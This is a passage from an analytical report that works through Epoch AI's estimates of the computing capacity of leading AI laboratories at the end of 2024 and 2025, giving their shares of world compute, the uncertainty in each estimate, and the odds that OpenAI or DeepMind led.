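$16.3 billion × 0.874 ÷ 0.583 ≈ $24.4 billion a year.

The next step is to divide by the cost of renting one H100e for the 8,760 hours in a year. Epoch AI's spending model gives a central estimate of 1.64 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. On the smooth-growth arithmetic above, that corresponds to a price of about $1.70 an hour:

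$24.4 billion ÷ ($1.70 × 8,760) ≈ 1.64 million.

At $1.60 an hour, the estimate would be 1.74 million, the same as the power estimate. Both prices are plausible. An August 2025 survey of rental prices by the research firm SemiAnalysis implies $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour for long contracts. OpenAI was probably still paying more for some chips under older contracts.

The estimates differ more for the end of 2024. The spending method gives 506,000 H100e (297,000 to 773,000) and the power method gives 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000). If OpenAI's spending grew smoothly, it had reached about $10 billion a year by then, or about $3 an hour for each of 384,000 H100e. One-year H100 rentals cost that much in 2023, but the price fell to just over $2 an hour during 2024.

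Old contracts probably explain part of the difference. A laboratory that signed when chips were scarce keeps paying the old, higher price, so dividing its bill by the current market price overestimates how many chips it has. A100s would also make the compute estimate too high, since they do less computation per dollar and made up more of the fleet in 2024 than in 2025.

Spending growth within each year may explain some of the rest. If OpenAI's spending rose mostly in late 2025, the rate was below $10 billion at the end of 2024 and above $24.4 billion at the end of 2025. Both changes would bring the spending estimates closer to the power estimates. But the rate at the end of 2024 can't have been much below $7 billion unless spending fell during the year, because the year's total was $6.8 billion. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate for both years. This seems right, especially for 2024, because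 OpenAI disclosed its capacity directly and the estimate doesn't require guessing when the money was spent.

Two other pieces of evidence roughly support this estimate. Nvidia said in its annual report that "one AI research and deployment company", a description OpenAI uses for itself, had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. This is consistent with OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e, which would be about 13% of everything Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, cites press reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 showed costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. The payments to Microsoft are about the size of the reported cloud bill, though OpenAI also rented from Oracle and CoreWeave, and the payments may have covered more than computing.

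The spending method is least accurate when a laboratory buys compute in a hurry. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) describes how Anthropic ran short of capacity and bought $5 billion of short-term computing at well above its long-term prices. Dividing that $5 billion by a long-term price would overestimate how much compute Anthropic bought.

### A rival's estimate of Anthropic

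Even Anthropic's IPO filing does not give its capacity in gigawatts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company listed chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD but not their proportions. The best available figure comes from OpenAI, which told its own investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in making its competitor look small and could also have made an honest mistake, so Epoch AI allows a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. The low end also covers most of the risk that the memo was referring to facility power. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was almost certainly right that it was well ahead, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money.

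Nvidia's sales mix won't serve to convert Anthropic's power into compute, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips make up much of the fleet. A megawatt of Trainium2 gives about 754 H100e, against about 977 for a typical mix of Nvidia chips and TPUs. Epoch AI estimates the Trainium share from Project Rainier, Amazon's programme of data centres for Anthropic. Its main campus, in Indiana, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025 and an IT capacity of just over 600 megawatts. That is about 44% of 1.4 GW, and Anthropic also uses Trainium chips elsewhere. With a central estimate of 52%, the average for the fleet is

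0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977 ≈ 860 H100e per MW,

and 1,380 megawatts at that rate come to 1.19 million H100e. The 90% interval is 0.84 to 1.72 million.

An error in the Trainium share would have little effect on the estimate. Raising the share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million. The 52% is also consistent with Amazon's own disclosure. The 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon reported would draw about 1.2 GW, so if Trainium2 made up half of Anthropic's fleet, Anthropic would have had 58% of those chips. That is plausible because Anthropic is by far their largest outside customer. The estimate depends much more on whether OpenAI's 1.4 GW was right.

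### What the known sites add

Amazon's Indiana campus has about 470,000 H100e. Another Amazon site, in Mississippi, has about 200,000, and at least one industry analyst believes that it also serves Anthropic. Epoch AI concludes that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e from the two campuses. Anthropic also rented significant numbers of Nvidia chips and TPUs from Amazon and Google, but nobody outside the companies has counted them.

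The sites give a fairly firm minimum of around half a million, independent of OpenAI's memo. They are consistent with a total above a million but can't be used to distinguish 1.0 million from 1.4 million. Site figures also go out of date quickly. By 2026 Epoch AI listed the Indiana campus at roughly 700,000 H100e, and using that number for the end of 2025 would overstate the campus's compute by about half.

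### The conflict with Anthropic's spending

Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI. If the memo was right, it had about 74% as much power as OpenAI. Epoch AI suggests several possible reasons for the gap between these ratios: Anthropic may have grown mostly late in the year, its chips may be cheaper, its fleet may deliver less compute per watt, or the two figures may rest on different accounting.

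Citing Anthropic's filing, Tom's Hardware reports that the company spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. If the full-year figure of $6.8 billion is right, it spent about $4.5 billion in the second half, nearly twice as much. If that growth continued through December, Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $12 billion a year by the end of 2025, half of OpenAI's rate if its spending also grew smoothly. Differences in timing therefore explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

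Cheaper chips could explain much of the remaining gap. At $12 billion a year, 1.19 million H100e would cost about $1.17 an hour each, compared with $1.60 for OpenAI based on its power estimate. A discount of about a quarter is plausible for a fleet with many Trainium chips and TPUs. But if Anthropic had paid OpenAI's price, it could have rented only about 870,000 H100e for the same money, which is close to the bottom of the interval.

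This arithmetic mixes a company filing with press reports, which may define compute spending differently. Some of Epoch AI's data on Anthropic's 2025 finances are also projections the company made that December. Even so, the spending evidence suggests that Anthropic's true figure is more likely below 1.19 million than above it.

For the end of 2024, spending is nearly all there is. Epoch AI starts with $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025, allows for growth that was somewhat faster late in 2025, and gets a rate of $3.58 billion a year at the turn of the year. With an average price of $1.95 an hour,

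$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e,

with an interval of 145,000 to 298,000. The filing supports the spending rate. The $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025 means an average pace of about $4.7 billion a year, which fits $3.6 billion at the start of January if spending rose by around 30% a quarter. A year earlier the fleet was far smaller. Anthropic spent just $433 million on compute in the whole of 2023, according to You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, so it probably ended that year with a few tens of thousands of H100e.

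### Counting the chips at Colossus

For SpaceXAI, the chips can mostly be counted site by site. Its parent company, SpaceX, owns two large campuses near Memphis, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and has described them in statements and financial filings. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 Blackwells at the end of 2025. Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s, which had come online by October. Together they make

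200,000 + (30,000 + 110,000) × 2.53 ≈ 554,000 H100e.

The main uncertainty about the campuses is when their chips started running. Another 110,000 Blackwells, equivalent to 278,000 H100s, came online at Colossus 2 by April 2026. A model based on satellite images suggests that they were not yet running in January, but Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that at least some were running by the end of December.

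SpaceXAI probably rented some chips as well. In 2024 it trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle, and it may have kept renting them. SpaceX's filing combines cloud bills with other infrastructure costs, so it gives only a loose limit on rented capacity. Epoch AI thinks $1 to $2 billion of cloud spending in 2025 is plausible, which would pay for 57,000 to 114,000 H100e at $2 an hour. It uses a range of 30,000 to 120,000 H100e.

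Epoch AI has published two totals for SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025. Its methodology gives 635,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 587,000 to 787,000, and its data announcement gives 615,000, with an interval of 551,000 to 700,000. The lower total equals the 554,000 at Colossus plus the central estimate of 61,000 for everything else, so the difference probably comes from how the two versions count the late-arriving Blackwells. That can't be the whole explanation, because the announcement's interval starts slightly below the 554,000 that the methodology treats as fixed. The two totals differ by 3%, and on either one SpaceXAI had a little over a third of OpenAI's compute.

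For the end of 2024, Epoch AI counts the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1, about two thirds of the next 100,000, and 34,000 H100e elsewhere. This gives a total of 203,000 H100e, with an interval of 171,000 to 237,000.

Colossus also allows a rough test of the power method, because SpaceX has disclosed both chips and power there. SpaceX said the two sites had a capacity of 1.0 GW at the end of March 2026, when they had about 832,000 H100e by Epoch AI's count. At the watts per chip used for OpenAI, those chips would need about 0.83 GW. Someone who knew the mix of chips and assumed all 1.0 GW was IT power would have estimated a million H100e, about a fifth too many.

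SpaceX may have included some cooling in its figure, or its equipment may draw more power than Epoch AI's central assumption. It may also have had chips running that the count misses. We can't tell from one company's sites how OpenAI measures power, but the same discrepancy at OpenAI would lower the estimate of its compute to about 1.4 million H100e. That is within the published interval and is a reason to take the interval's lower half seriously.

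| Laboratory | End of 2023 (H100e) | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 103,000 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) |
| Anthropic | a few tens of thousands | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) |
| SpaceXAI | | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 635,000 (587,000–787,000) |

The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals, and Anthropic's figure for 2023 is the rough estimate inferred from its spending. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* still showed September as the last update of the estimates for individual laboratories.

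### Models that cloud companies serve

Microsoft, Amazon and Google also run laboratories' models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI counts the chips used for this in Anthropic's total but not in OpenAI's, following each company's accounting.

The case for counting Microsoft's chips is that they run OpenAI's models for paying users, as much of OpenAI's own compute does. But OpenAI did not pay for the chips and received only 20% of the revenue in 2025. The case became weaker still in April 2026, when the two companies renegotiated their agreement and OpenAI stopped receiving any of this revenue.

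Anthropic pays for the chips. According to Tom's Hardware, it also records the customers' full payments as its own revenue and gives its cloud partners a share, which it lists under sales and marketing in its filing.

The amounts are uncertain. For OpenAI, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that Microsoft's chips would add around 25%, with 50% as an upper bound. By September Epoch AI was describing 25% as the high estimate. For Anthropic, the calculation starts from the $360 million that it reportedly paid its cloud partners in 2025. The partners seem to get about half of the gross profit on these sales. With a gross margin of 40 to 80%, their cut is 20 to 40% of the revenue, so total sales through them were

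$360 million ÷ 0.4 to $360 million ÷ 0.2 = $0.9 to $1.8 billion.

Epoch AI settles on an estimate of roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25% of Anthropic's revenue from running models. Most of Anthropic's computing went to research and training, so the chips used for these sales were about 10% of its total chips.

Treating the two companies differently makes Anthropic look closer to OpenAI than it would under a common rule. The published figures put Anthropic's compute at 68% of OpenAI's. Leaving out the partners' chips for both companies would reduce Anthropic's total to about 1.07 million H100e, or 61% of OpenAI's. Including them for both, with the high estimate for Microsoft, would raise OpenAI's total to about 2.2 million H100e and put Anthropic's at 55% of that.

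OpenAI has not said whether its 1.9 GW figure includes the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models. Epoch AI thinks it probably doesn't. If the figure does include them, and they equal a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, the estimate of the compute that OpenAI controls falls from 1.74 million to about 1.4 million H100e.

The better rule depends on what the total is for. An estimate of how much compute a laboratory could put into its next model should leave out the partners' chips, since the laboratory can't redirect them. They should be counted when the aim is to find how much of the world's hardware runs one developer's models. The choice may matter more as cloud sales grow. In early 2026 OpenAI claimed that applying its own accounting rules to Anthropic would cut Anthropic's annualised revenue of $30 billion by $8 billion. If so, cloud partners were by then handling more than a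 quarter of Anthropic's sales.

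## Estimating the compute of a laboratory inside a larger company

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs run mostly on chips that their parent companies own. Chip sales give a fairly good idea of how much compute Google and Meta hold (5 million and 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025), but neither company publishes how much of it goes to its laboratory. The two laboratories also have no cloud bills for the press to report, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Estimates for them therefore depend more on judgement than estimates for the other laboratories.

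It is also unclear which compute to count, because the parent's older business overlaps with the laboratory's work. Epoch AI tries to leave out the older business, such as choosing which advertisements to show. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) that it had been adding Gemini models to its advertising system almost every month for two years, to work out what people were searching for. The chips doing that work run a DeepMind model for the advertising business. Epoch AI thinks its range for DeepMind is wide enough to cover such cases.

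### From Google's chips to DeepMind's

Epoch AI starts with the chips Google owns, subtracts those not yet installed, and multiplies the rest by DeepMind's share. To estimate that share, it splits the installed chips into those that serve Google Cloud and those that serve the rest of the company, then guesses how much of each group is DeepMind's.

| Input | Central estimate | 90% interval | Basis |
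|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Google owns (H100e) | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million | Estimated from chip sales |
| Part in operation | 69% | 55–88% | Assumed deployment lag |
| Cloud's share of working chips | 50% | 45–55% | Company statement |
| DeepMind's share of the Cloud half | 35% | 20–61% | Judgement |
| DeepMind's share of the other half | 57% | 40–81% | Judgement |

DeepMind's share of all Google's working chips is then

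0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%,

and its compute at the end of 2025 is

4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100e,

with a 90% interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million.

DeepMind has a share of the Cloud half because Google counts the computing under Cloud when a business pays to use Gemini. Google rents the rest of that half to outside customers, including Anthropic. The other half of Google's chips covers DeepMind's research, the Gemini app, the AI-written answers in Google Search, and all of Google's other machine learning, such as video recommendations and maps.

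All Google has disclosed about how it divides its compute is that about half goes to Cloud, and this figure is vague. For 2025, Epoch AI relies on a press report that Google expected to give Cloud around half of its computing capacity. For 2026, Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors on the February call that "just over half of our ML compute" would go to Cloud. She was answering a question about capital spending, so she may have meant the chips Google was about to buy, not its whole fleet. She repeated the figure at a March conference, again while discussing investment (Alphabet, 2026). She didn't say on either occasion whether Google measures the split in dollars, electrical power or computing speed.

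The estimate barely depends on Cloud's share. If that share were 60% instead of 50%, DeepMind's overall share would fall only from 46% to about 44%, because DeepMind has a substantial part of both Cloud's compute and the rest. The two guesses matter much more, since adding ten percentage points to either one adds about 170,000 H100e to DeepMind's total.

The deployment lag matters too, because Google's stock of chips grew 3.7-fold during 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI assumed a lag of one quarter and estimated Google's working fleet at around 4 million H100e. The September model gives 3.42 million. A 46% share of the larger fleet would give DeepMind 1.84 million H100e, more than the central estimate for OpenAI.

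### What Alphabet's accounts imply

Alphabet divides most of its costs among three segments: Google Services (including search, advertising and YouTube), Google Cloud, and a group of smaller businesses. It reports the remainder as "Alphabet-level activities", which came to $16.8 billion in 2025, up from $10.5 billion in 2024. According to Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, this line includes the pay of staff who develop its general AI models and the cost of the computing infrastructure they use. Alphabet charges other infrastructure costs to the segments, generally by usage, headcount or revenue. So the line should cover most of DeepMind's research and training but little of the computing that serves Gemini's users.

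It also covers philanthropy, legal costs and some other overheads. In its fourth-quarter results, Alphabet (2026) reported a loss of $5.9 billion on these activities, or nearly $24 billion at an annual rate. But that annual rate probably overstates AI spending, because the timing of charitable gifts raised overheads that quarter. Epoch AI estimates that AI research alone cost $15 to $20 billion a year at the end of 2025.

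To convert this into chips, we need to know how much of the money went on computing and what the computing cost. OpenAI spent about $8 billion of its $19 billion research budget on compute in 2025, or 42%. Epoch AI thinks that Google pays less than $1 per H100e-hour. It has no cloud company's profit to cover, and SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed. If DeepMind spent the same fraction on compute as OpenAI, and paid $1 an hour, the middle of the spending range would give

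$17.5 billion × 0.42 ÷ ($1 × 8,760) ≈ 840,000 H100e

for research and training. The price is the weakest part of this. Most of Google's chips in 2025 were older than the TPUv7 and did less arithmetic per dollar, and at $1.30 an hour the answer would be about 650,000. Epoch AI's own rougher calculation, with half the money going on compute, gives more than a million, which it considers perhaps too high.

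If 840,000 H100e for research is about right, Epoch AI's guess of 57% for the non-Cloud half looks low. That share of the half's 1.71 million H100e is about 975,000. Subtracting research leaves only around 135,000 for AI answers in Search and the Gemini app, which had over 750 million monthly users. OpenAI was using about 870,000 H100e to serve about a billion users. Google may well have used far less per user, but probably not that much less.

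The guess for the Cloud half may be too high. It assigns about 600,000 H100e to business use of Gemini. Epoch AI and the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures both believe that Google sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI did. Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training in 2025, so its inference for all customers probably used less than 600,000 H100e. Google could have sold less and still used more chips, for example by charging lower prices, but a DeepMind share of 25% seems at least as plausible as 35%.

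These two corrections would roughly cancel. With 25% of the Cloud half and 67% of the other half, DeepMind would still have 46% of the total. The central estimate of 1.58 million therefore seems more reliable than the guesses behind it. Epoch AI's model assumes that if one guess is too low, the other probably is too, which widens the interval. If the errors are more likely to offset each other, as this evidence suggests, the true uncertainty is somewhat smaller.

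### The 40% estimate for training

SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training, presumably including research, takes about 40% of Google's computing capacity. This would be 1.37 million H100e. Google doesn't count training under Cloud, so all of it would have to come from the other half of the fleet and would take up 80% of that half. That would leave about 340,000 H100e for Gemini's consumer products, advertising, YouTube and everything else. Epoch AI points out that running the consumer products could easily use up what remains.

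It would also be hard to pay for 1.37 million H100e out of the research budget. At $1 an hour, they would cost $12 billion a year, and Epoch AI estimates that Alphabet spends $15 to $20 billion on all of its AI research. That would leave $3 to $8 billion for everything else, while OpenAI spent $11 billion on research costs other than compute.

The two claims about Google may still be compatible if they use different measures. Cloud might receive half of Google's spending on machine-learning equipment but less than half of its computing power, because Cloud's outside customers use more Nvidia chips. The 40% figure for training is probably too high if taken literally, but it is still evidence that DeepMind's share is large.

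Google's other uses of AI are the main reason to think DeepMind's share might be smaller. Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's, and Meta seems to use roughly 800,000 H100e to recommend posts and advertisements. If Google needed as much, about 900,000 H100e would remain in the non-Cloud half, only slightly more than the accounts suggest for DeepMind's research alone. Epoch AI considers anything from a third to two thirds of Google's total plausible for DeepMind, and none of this evidence rules out either end of that range.

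The estimate for the end of 2024, 420,000 H100e with an interval of 214,000 to 775,000, is weaker still. Google had given no Cloud split for that year, so Epoch AI assumed that DeepMind had between 25% and 76% of the working fleet, with a central value of 44%. DeepMind's compute appears to have grown nearly fourfold during 2025, but this mostly reflects the growth of Google's whole fleet. We can't infer from it whether Google was giving DeepMind higher priority.

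### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta did not have a chip rental business in 2025, so its fleet is split only between the laboratory and the company's other work. Most of the other work is recommender systems, the models that choose which posts, videos and advertisements each person sees on Facebook and Instagram. They use some of the same methods as language models, and Meta trains them on thousands of chips. They also support an advertising business that brings in over $200 billion a year, so Meta has good reason to keep giving them chips.

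Epoch AI begins with 1.84 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 458,000 of AMD's. It assumes that 74% of them were running, which is higher than for Google because Meta's fleet was growing more slowly. This gives 1.72 million H100e in operation. Epoch AI then gives the laboratory 52% of them, with a 90% interval of 33 to 81%, and adds about 91,000 H100e of rented capacity. The result is 996,000 H100e, with an interval of 606,000 to 1.64 million. (The central figures don't add up exactly because the model combines whole ranges of values.)

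The 52% is a judgement, and Epoch AI calls its range "pretty rough". Meta's one official statement on the matter hardly narrows it. In early 2025 the company said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, not to generative AI, but the core business also includes ordinary servers and other equipment. Suppose that 70% of capital spending went to AI and the other 30% all counted as core business. Meta's statement would be true whether the core business took 51% of the total or 80%. At 51%, recommenders got 21% and the laboratory got 49%, which is 70% of the AI spending. At 80%, the laboratory got 20%, which is 29% of the AI spending.

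Outside analysts give narrower figures, but with little explanation. Some said on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommenders used 50 to 60% of Meta's chips. SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the compute that Meta added in 2025 to the laboratory. The laboratory's share of the whole fleet also depends on how much compute it had before. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's frontier AI teams had 248,000 H100e at the end of 2024, or 45% of a working fleet of 562,000. If the laboratory received half of the 1.16 million H100e that Meta brought into use over the next year, it would have had about 830,000 H100e of Meta's own chips at the end of 2025, or 48% of the working fleet.

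The laboratory could have started with much less. The firmest evidence for 2024 is a cluster of 100,000 H100s that Meta said it would use to train its Llama 4 models. If the laboratory had little else, it began 2025 with a bit under 20% of the working fleet, and receiving half of the chips added after that would bring it to only about 40%. However, Meta turned sharply towards frontier AI in the second half of 2025. It spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in the head of the data company Scale AI, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute". Meta could have given the laboratory existing chips as well as new ones. A share of around half is a reasonable compromise, but 40% would fit the evidence almost as well.

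### Meta's rented chips

In late 2025 Meta signed large contracts to rent computing from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius, another AI cloud company. Under the reported terms, the contracts would eventually cost $7 to $8 billion a year. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, that would pay for over 600,000 H100e, so the estimate of Meta's compute depends heavily on whether the capacity was running by December.

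CoreWeave's accounts suggest that most of its share was not. Two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 65% of its $2 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and nobody else provided more than 10%. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most $200 million a quarter, or $800 million a year, about a third of the contract's full annual rate. Epoch AI gives a 25% chance that none of Meta's rented capacity was running at the end of 2025. Its central estimate is a spending rate of $1.06 billion a year at $1.34 an hour:

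$1.06 billion ÷ ($1.34 × 8,760) ≈ 90,000 H100e.

It assigns all of this to the laboratory. Even the top of its range, 279,000, would matter less than the uncertainty about how Meta divides its own chips.

### What disclosure would narrow the ranges

If Google confirmed that DeepMind used exactly 46% of its working chips, the interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million H100e would shrink to about 1.2 to 2.1 million. Narrowing it further would require better information about how many of Google's chips were running. A single figure for DeepMind's computing power in gigawatts, like the one OpenAI published for itself, would address both uncertainties. Alphabet could also state how much of its Alphabet-level spending goes on computing infrastructure, which would replace the 42% borrowed from OpenAI. It must already have figures of this kind, since Ashkenazi said that the company very frequently tracks how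 each area uses its compute and moves capacity to where it is needed.

Knowing that the share was exactly 52% would narrow the interval for Meta from 606,000–1.64 million to roughly 800,000–1.3 million. Meta's accounts are less useful than Alphabet's because the company reports only two segments, its apps and its hardware division, and does not report the laboratory separately.

In their later 2026 statements, the companies said more about demand than about allocation. In October, Meta (2026) put its company-wide capital spending for the year at $135 to $145 billion. Its finance chief, Susan Li, said Muse, its new AI model, would need significant investment to reach more users, according to Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026). She also expected the cost efficiency of its computing to improve more than tenfold within a year, so even a large rise in use might not require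 many more chips.

Google's figures have the same limitation. Direct customers put about 10 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a minute through its models at the end of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 that had risen to nearly 32 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). But Google cut the cost of serving Gemini by 78% during 2025, and another cut of that size would let it process over four times as many tokens for the same money.

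Estimates for 2026 will also need a different starting point, partly because Google now sells some of its TPUs. Google has also agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX from October 2026, probably about 280,000 H100e in total, and how it will divide them between DeepMind and Cloud is also unknown. Meta may start renting out some of its own chips, in which case estimates will have to divide its fleet three ways, as they do Google's.

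## Turning the estimates into shares and stating the uncertainty

A laboratory's share is its compute divided by the world total on the same date. Epoch AI gives central estimates for five laboratories at the end of 2025. The world total for that date is 20 million H100e if we count every chip sold, 16 million if chips took one quarter to install, and 12 million if they took two.

| Laboratory | Compute used (million H100e) | 90% interval | Share of 12 million | Share of 16 million | Share of 20 million |
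|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 14.5% | 10.9% | 8.7% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 13.2% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 9.9% | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 8.3% | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 5.1% | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| All five | 6.13 | | 51.1% | 38.3% | 30.6% |

The SpaceXAI row uses the lower of Epoch AI's two published totals. The higher one, 635,000 H100e, would add less than 0.2 percentage points to any share.

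The last column understates what the laboratories had at the time because it compares working chips with a total that includes chips in transit and storage. It is more useful for comparing years.

In May 2026, before it published its full models, Epoch AI put OpenAI's share at 10 to 15%, the range between the 16 million and 12 million columns. It also judged that the five laboratories together were "probably still under half" of the world total. The 12 million column puts them at 51%, but that column overstates the shares.

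### Using the same lag on both sides

The 12 million column assumes that chips took two quarters to install, while the laboratories' own estimates assume about one. If installation really took two quarters, Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running. Epoch AI's central assumption is that 69% of Google's chips and 74% of Meta's were in operation, but at the slow end of its range these fall to 55% and 62%. DeepMind's compute would then be

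4.98 million × 0.55 × 0.46 = 1.26 million H100e,

which is 10.5% of 12 million, not 13.2%. The same change lowers Meta's laboratory to about 0.84 million, or 7%.

The estimate of OpenAI's compute also depends on the lag. A longer lag means that OpenAI added more of the older Hoppers and fewer Blackwells in 2025, so the same electrical power supports less computing. According to Epoch AI, uncertainty about the lag multiplies the result by a factor of 0.83 to 1.16. With the longest lag, OpenAI would have had about 1.45 million H100e out of a world total of 12 million, or 12%. With the shortest, half a quarter, it would have had about 2.0 million out of roughly 18 million, or 11%.

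If we use the same lag for OpenAI and for the world, OpenAI's share was about 11 to 12% whatever that lag is. The upper part of the published 10 to 15% range comes mostly from changing the lag for the world alone.

With a two-quarter lag throughout, the five laboratories together had about 5.4 million H100e, or 45% of the total. This calculation leaves Anthropic's estimate unchanged, although a longer lag would probably lower it a little too. The conclusion of "under half" therefore holds at either lag.

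It is also fairly robust to errors in the individual estimates. If those errors were independent, the combined compute of the five would have a 90% interval of very roughly 5.2 to 7.4 million H100e, or 33 to 46% of 16 million. The true interval is somewhat wider because the errors are partly shared, since the estimates for DeepMind and Meta both rely on Epoch AI's count of Nvidia's sales.

### Counting the same chips twice

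Shares of ownership and shares of use each add up to 100%, but a list that mixes the two adds up to more. The hyperscalers own 71% of the compute sold by the end of 2025, and other companies own the other 29%. Adding OpenAI's 9% and Anthropic's 6% would bring the total to 115%, because both laboratories use chips already counted as belonging to Microsoft, Amazon and other cloud companies. DeepMind's share is likewise part of Google's, so it can't be added either.

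This mistake is easy to make with a table that lists both owners and users. Epoch AI's list of record-setting data centres names SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as the user, so someone adding up sites by company could count the same chips for both. The list also names Anthropic as the user beside dates in 2024 and 2025, when xAI was still running its own work there, so a reader could credit Anthropic with the site more than a year early.

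Rentals between large companies make double counting worse. Google has agreed to rent chips from SpaceX, and it also rents computing to its cloud customers. If it passes some of SpaceX's chips on to a customer, the same chips could be counted in SpaceX's fleet, Google's capacity and the customer's total. Epoch AI avoids this in its DeepMind estimate by leaving out the chips that Google rents to others.

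### What moves OpenAI's share most

Some uncertainties affect the estimate of OpenAI's share far more than others. The table changes one assumption at a time from a baseline of 1.74 million H100e out of 16 million, or 10.9%. Rows are ordered from the largest possible change in the share to the smallest.

| Assumption | What changes | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 1.9 GW includes cooling and other building loads | Facility power is 1.1 to 1.7 times IT power | 6.2–9.6% |
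| Deployment lag, changed for the world alone | World total is 12 to 18 million H100e | 9.7–14.5% |
| Chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models | Subtract them from the 1.9 GW, or add 25% | 8.7–13.6% |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own power total | 10% too high to 20% too low | 9.4–12.6% |
| Power for computing equipment outside the servers | Adds 0 to 35% | 9.2–12.4% |
| Chips missing from the world count, or retired | World total is 14 to 17.8 million H100e | 9.8–12.5% |
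| Deployment lag, changed for both | Half a quarter to two quarters | 10.9–12.1% |
| Nvidia's prices | 10% error in the number of Nvidia chips | 10.2–11.7% |
| Rounding of the 1.9 GW | About 34 megawatts either way | 10.7–11.1% |

The first row would do the most damage, but Epoch AI gives it only a 10% chance. Using the same lag on both sides mostly removes the second. The third is partly a matter of definition, but if OpenAI confirmed that its 1.9 GW excludes Microsoft's chips, we could drop the lower figure of 8.7%.

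The estimate of OpenAI's share depends more on what OpenAI has disclosed, and how we interpret it, than on estimates of chip sales. Nvidia made about two thirds of the compute sold, so a 10% error in its chip count changes the world total by only 6 or 7%.

If we combine Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI with an error of about 10% in the world total, and apply the same lag to both estimates, we get a rough 90% range of about 8–14%. Treating the lag as a separate error in each estimate would widen the range to 8–16%.

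### Who led at the end of 2025

OpenAI's central estimate was about 160,000 H100e, or 10%, higher than DeepMind's. DeepMind's interval is so wide that it contains all of OpenAI's.

We can turn this overlap into approximate odds. Suppose that each estimate is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and that the two errors are independent. A 90% interval on a bell curve covers 3.29 standard deviations, so the standard deviations of the logarithms are

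OpenAI: ln(2.185 ÷ 1.251) ÷ 3.29 = 0.17

DeepMind: ln(2.549 ÷ 1.008) ÷ 3.29 = 0.28.

The difference between the two logarithms has a standard deviation of √(0.17² + 0.28²) = 0.33. The central estimates differ by ln(1.743 ÷ 1.583) = 0.096, or 0.29 standard deviations, so there is about a 60% chance that OpenAI was ahead.

The independence assumption isn't quite right, because a longer deployment lag would lower both estimates. Allowing for this barely changes the odds, but revising the estimates matters more. If Google's working fleet was 4 million H100e, as Epoch AI assumed in May, DeepMind would have had 1.84 million and OpenAI's chance of leading would fall to about 4 in 10.

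DeepMind's total includes the chips that serve Gemini to businesses through Google Cloud, but OpenAI's total excludes the chips that serve its models through Microsoft's cloud. Adding those chips at Epoch AI's high estimate would raise OpenAI's total to almost 2.2 million H100e and give it about an 8 in 10 chance of being the leading developer. Including them is fairer when comparing how much hardware runs each developer's models.

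The same method gives a probability of about 90% that OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic, and a slightly higher probability that it had more than Meta's laboratory. The 90% figure is probably too low, because the estimate for Anthropic comes from a memo that ranked OpenAI first.

Because we don't know which laboratory led, OpenAI's central estimate is a slightly low estimate of the leader's compute. In the cases where DeepMind was ahead, the leader's total was higher than OpenAI's. Under the same assumptions, the largest of the five laboratories' totals has a median of about 1.9 million H100e, or 12% of the world's working compute. The leading developer's share at the end of 2025 was therefore about 12%, while OpenAI's was closer to 11%.

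### How the leader's share changed from 2023 to 2025

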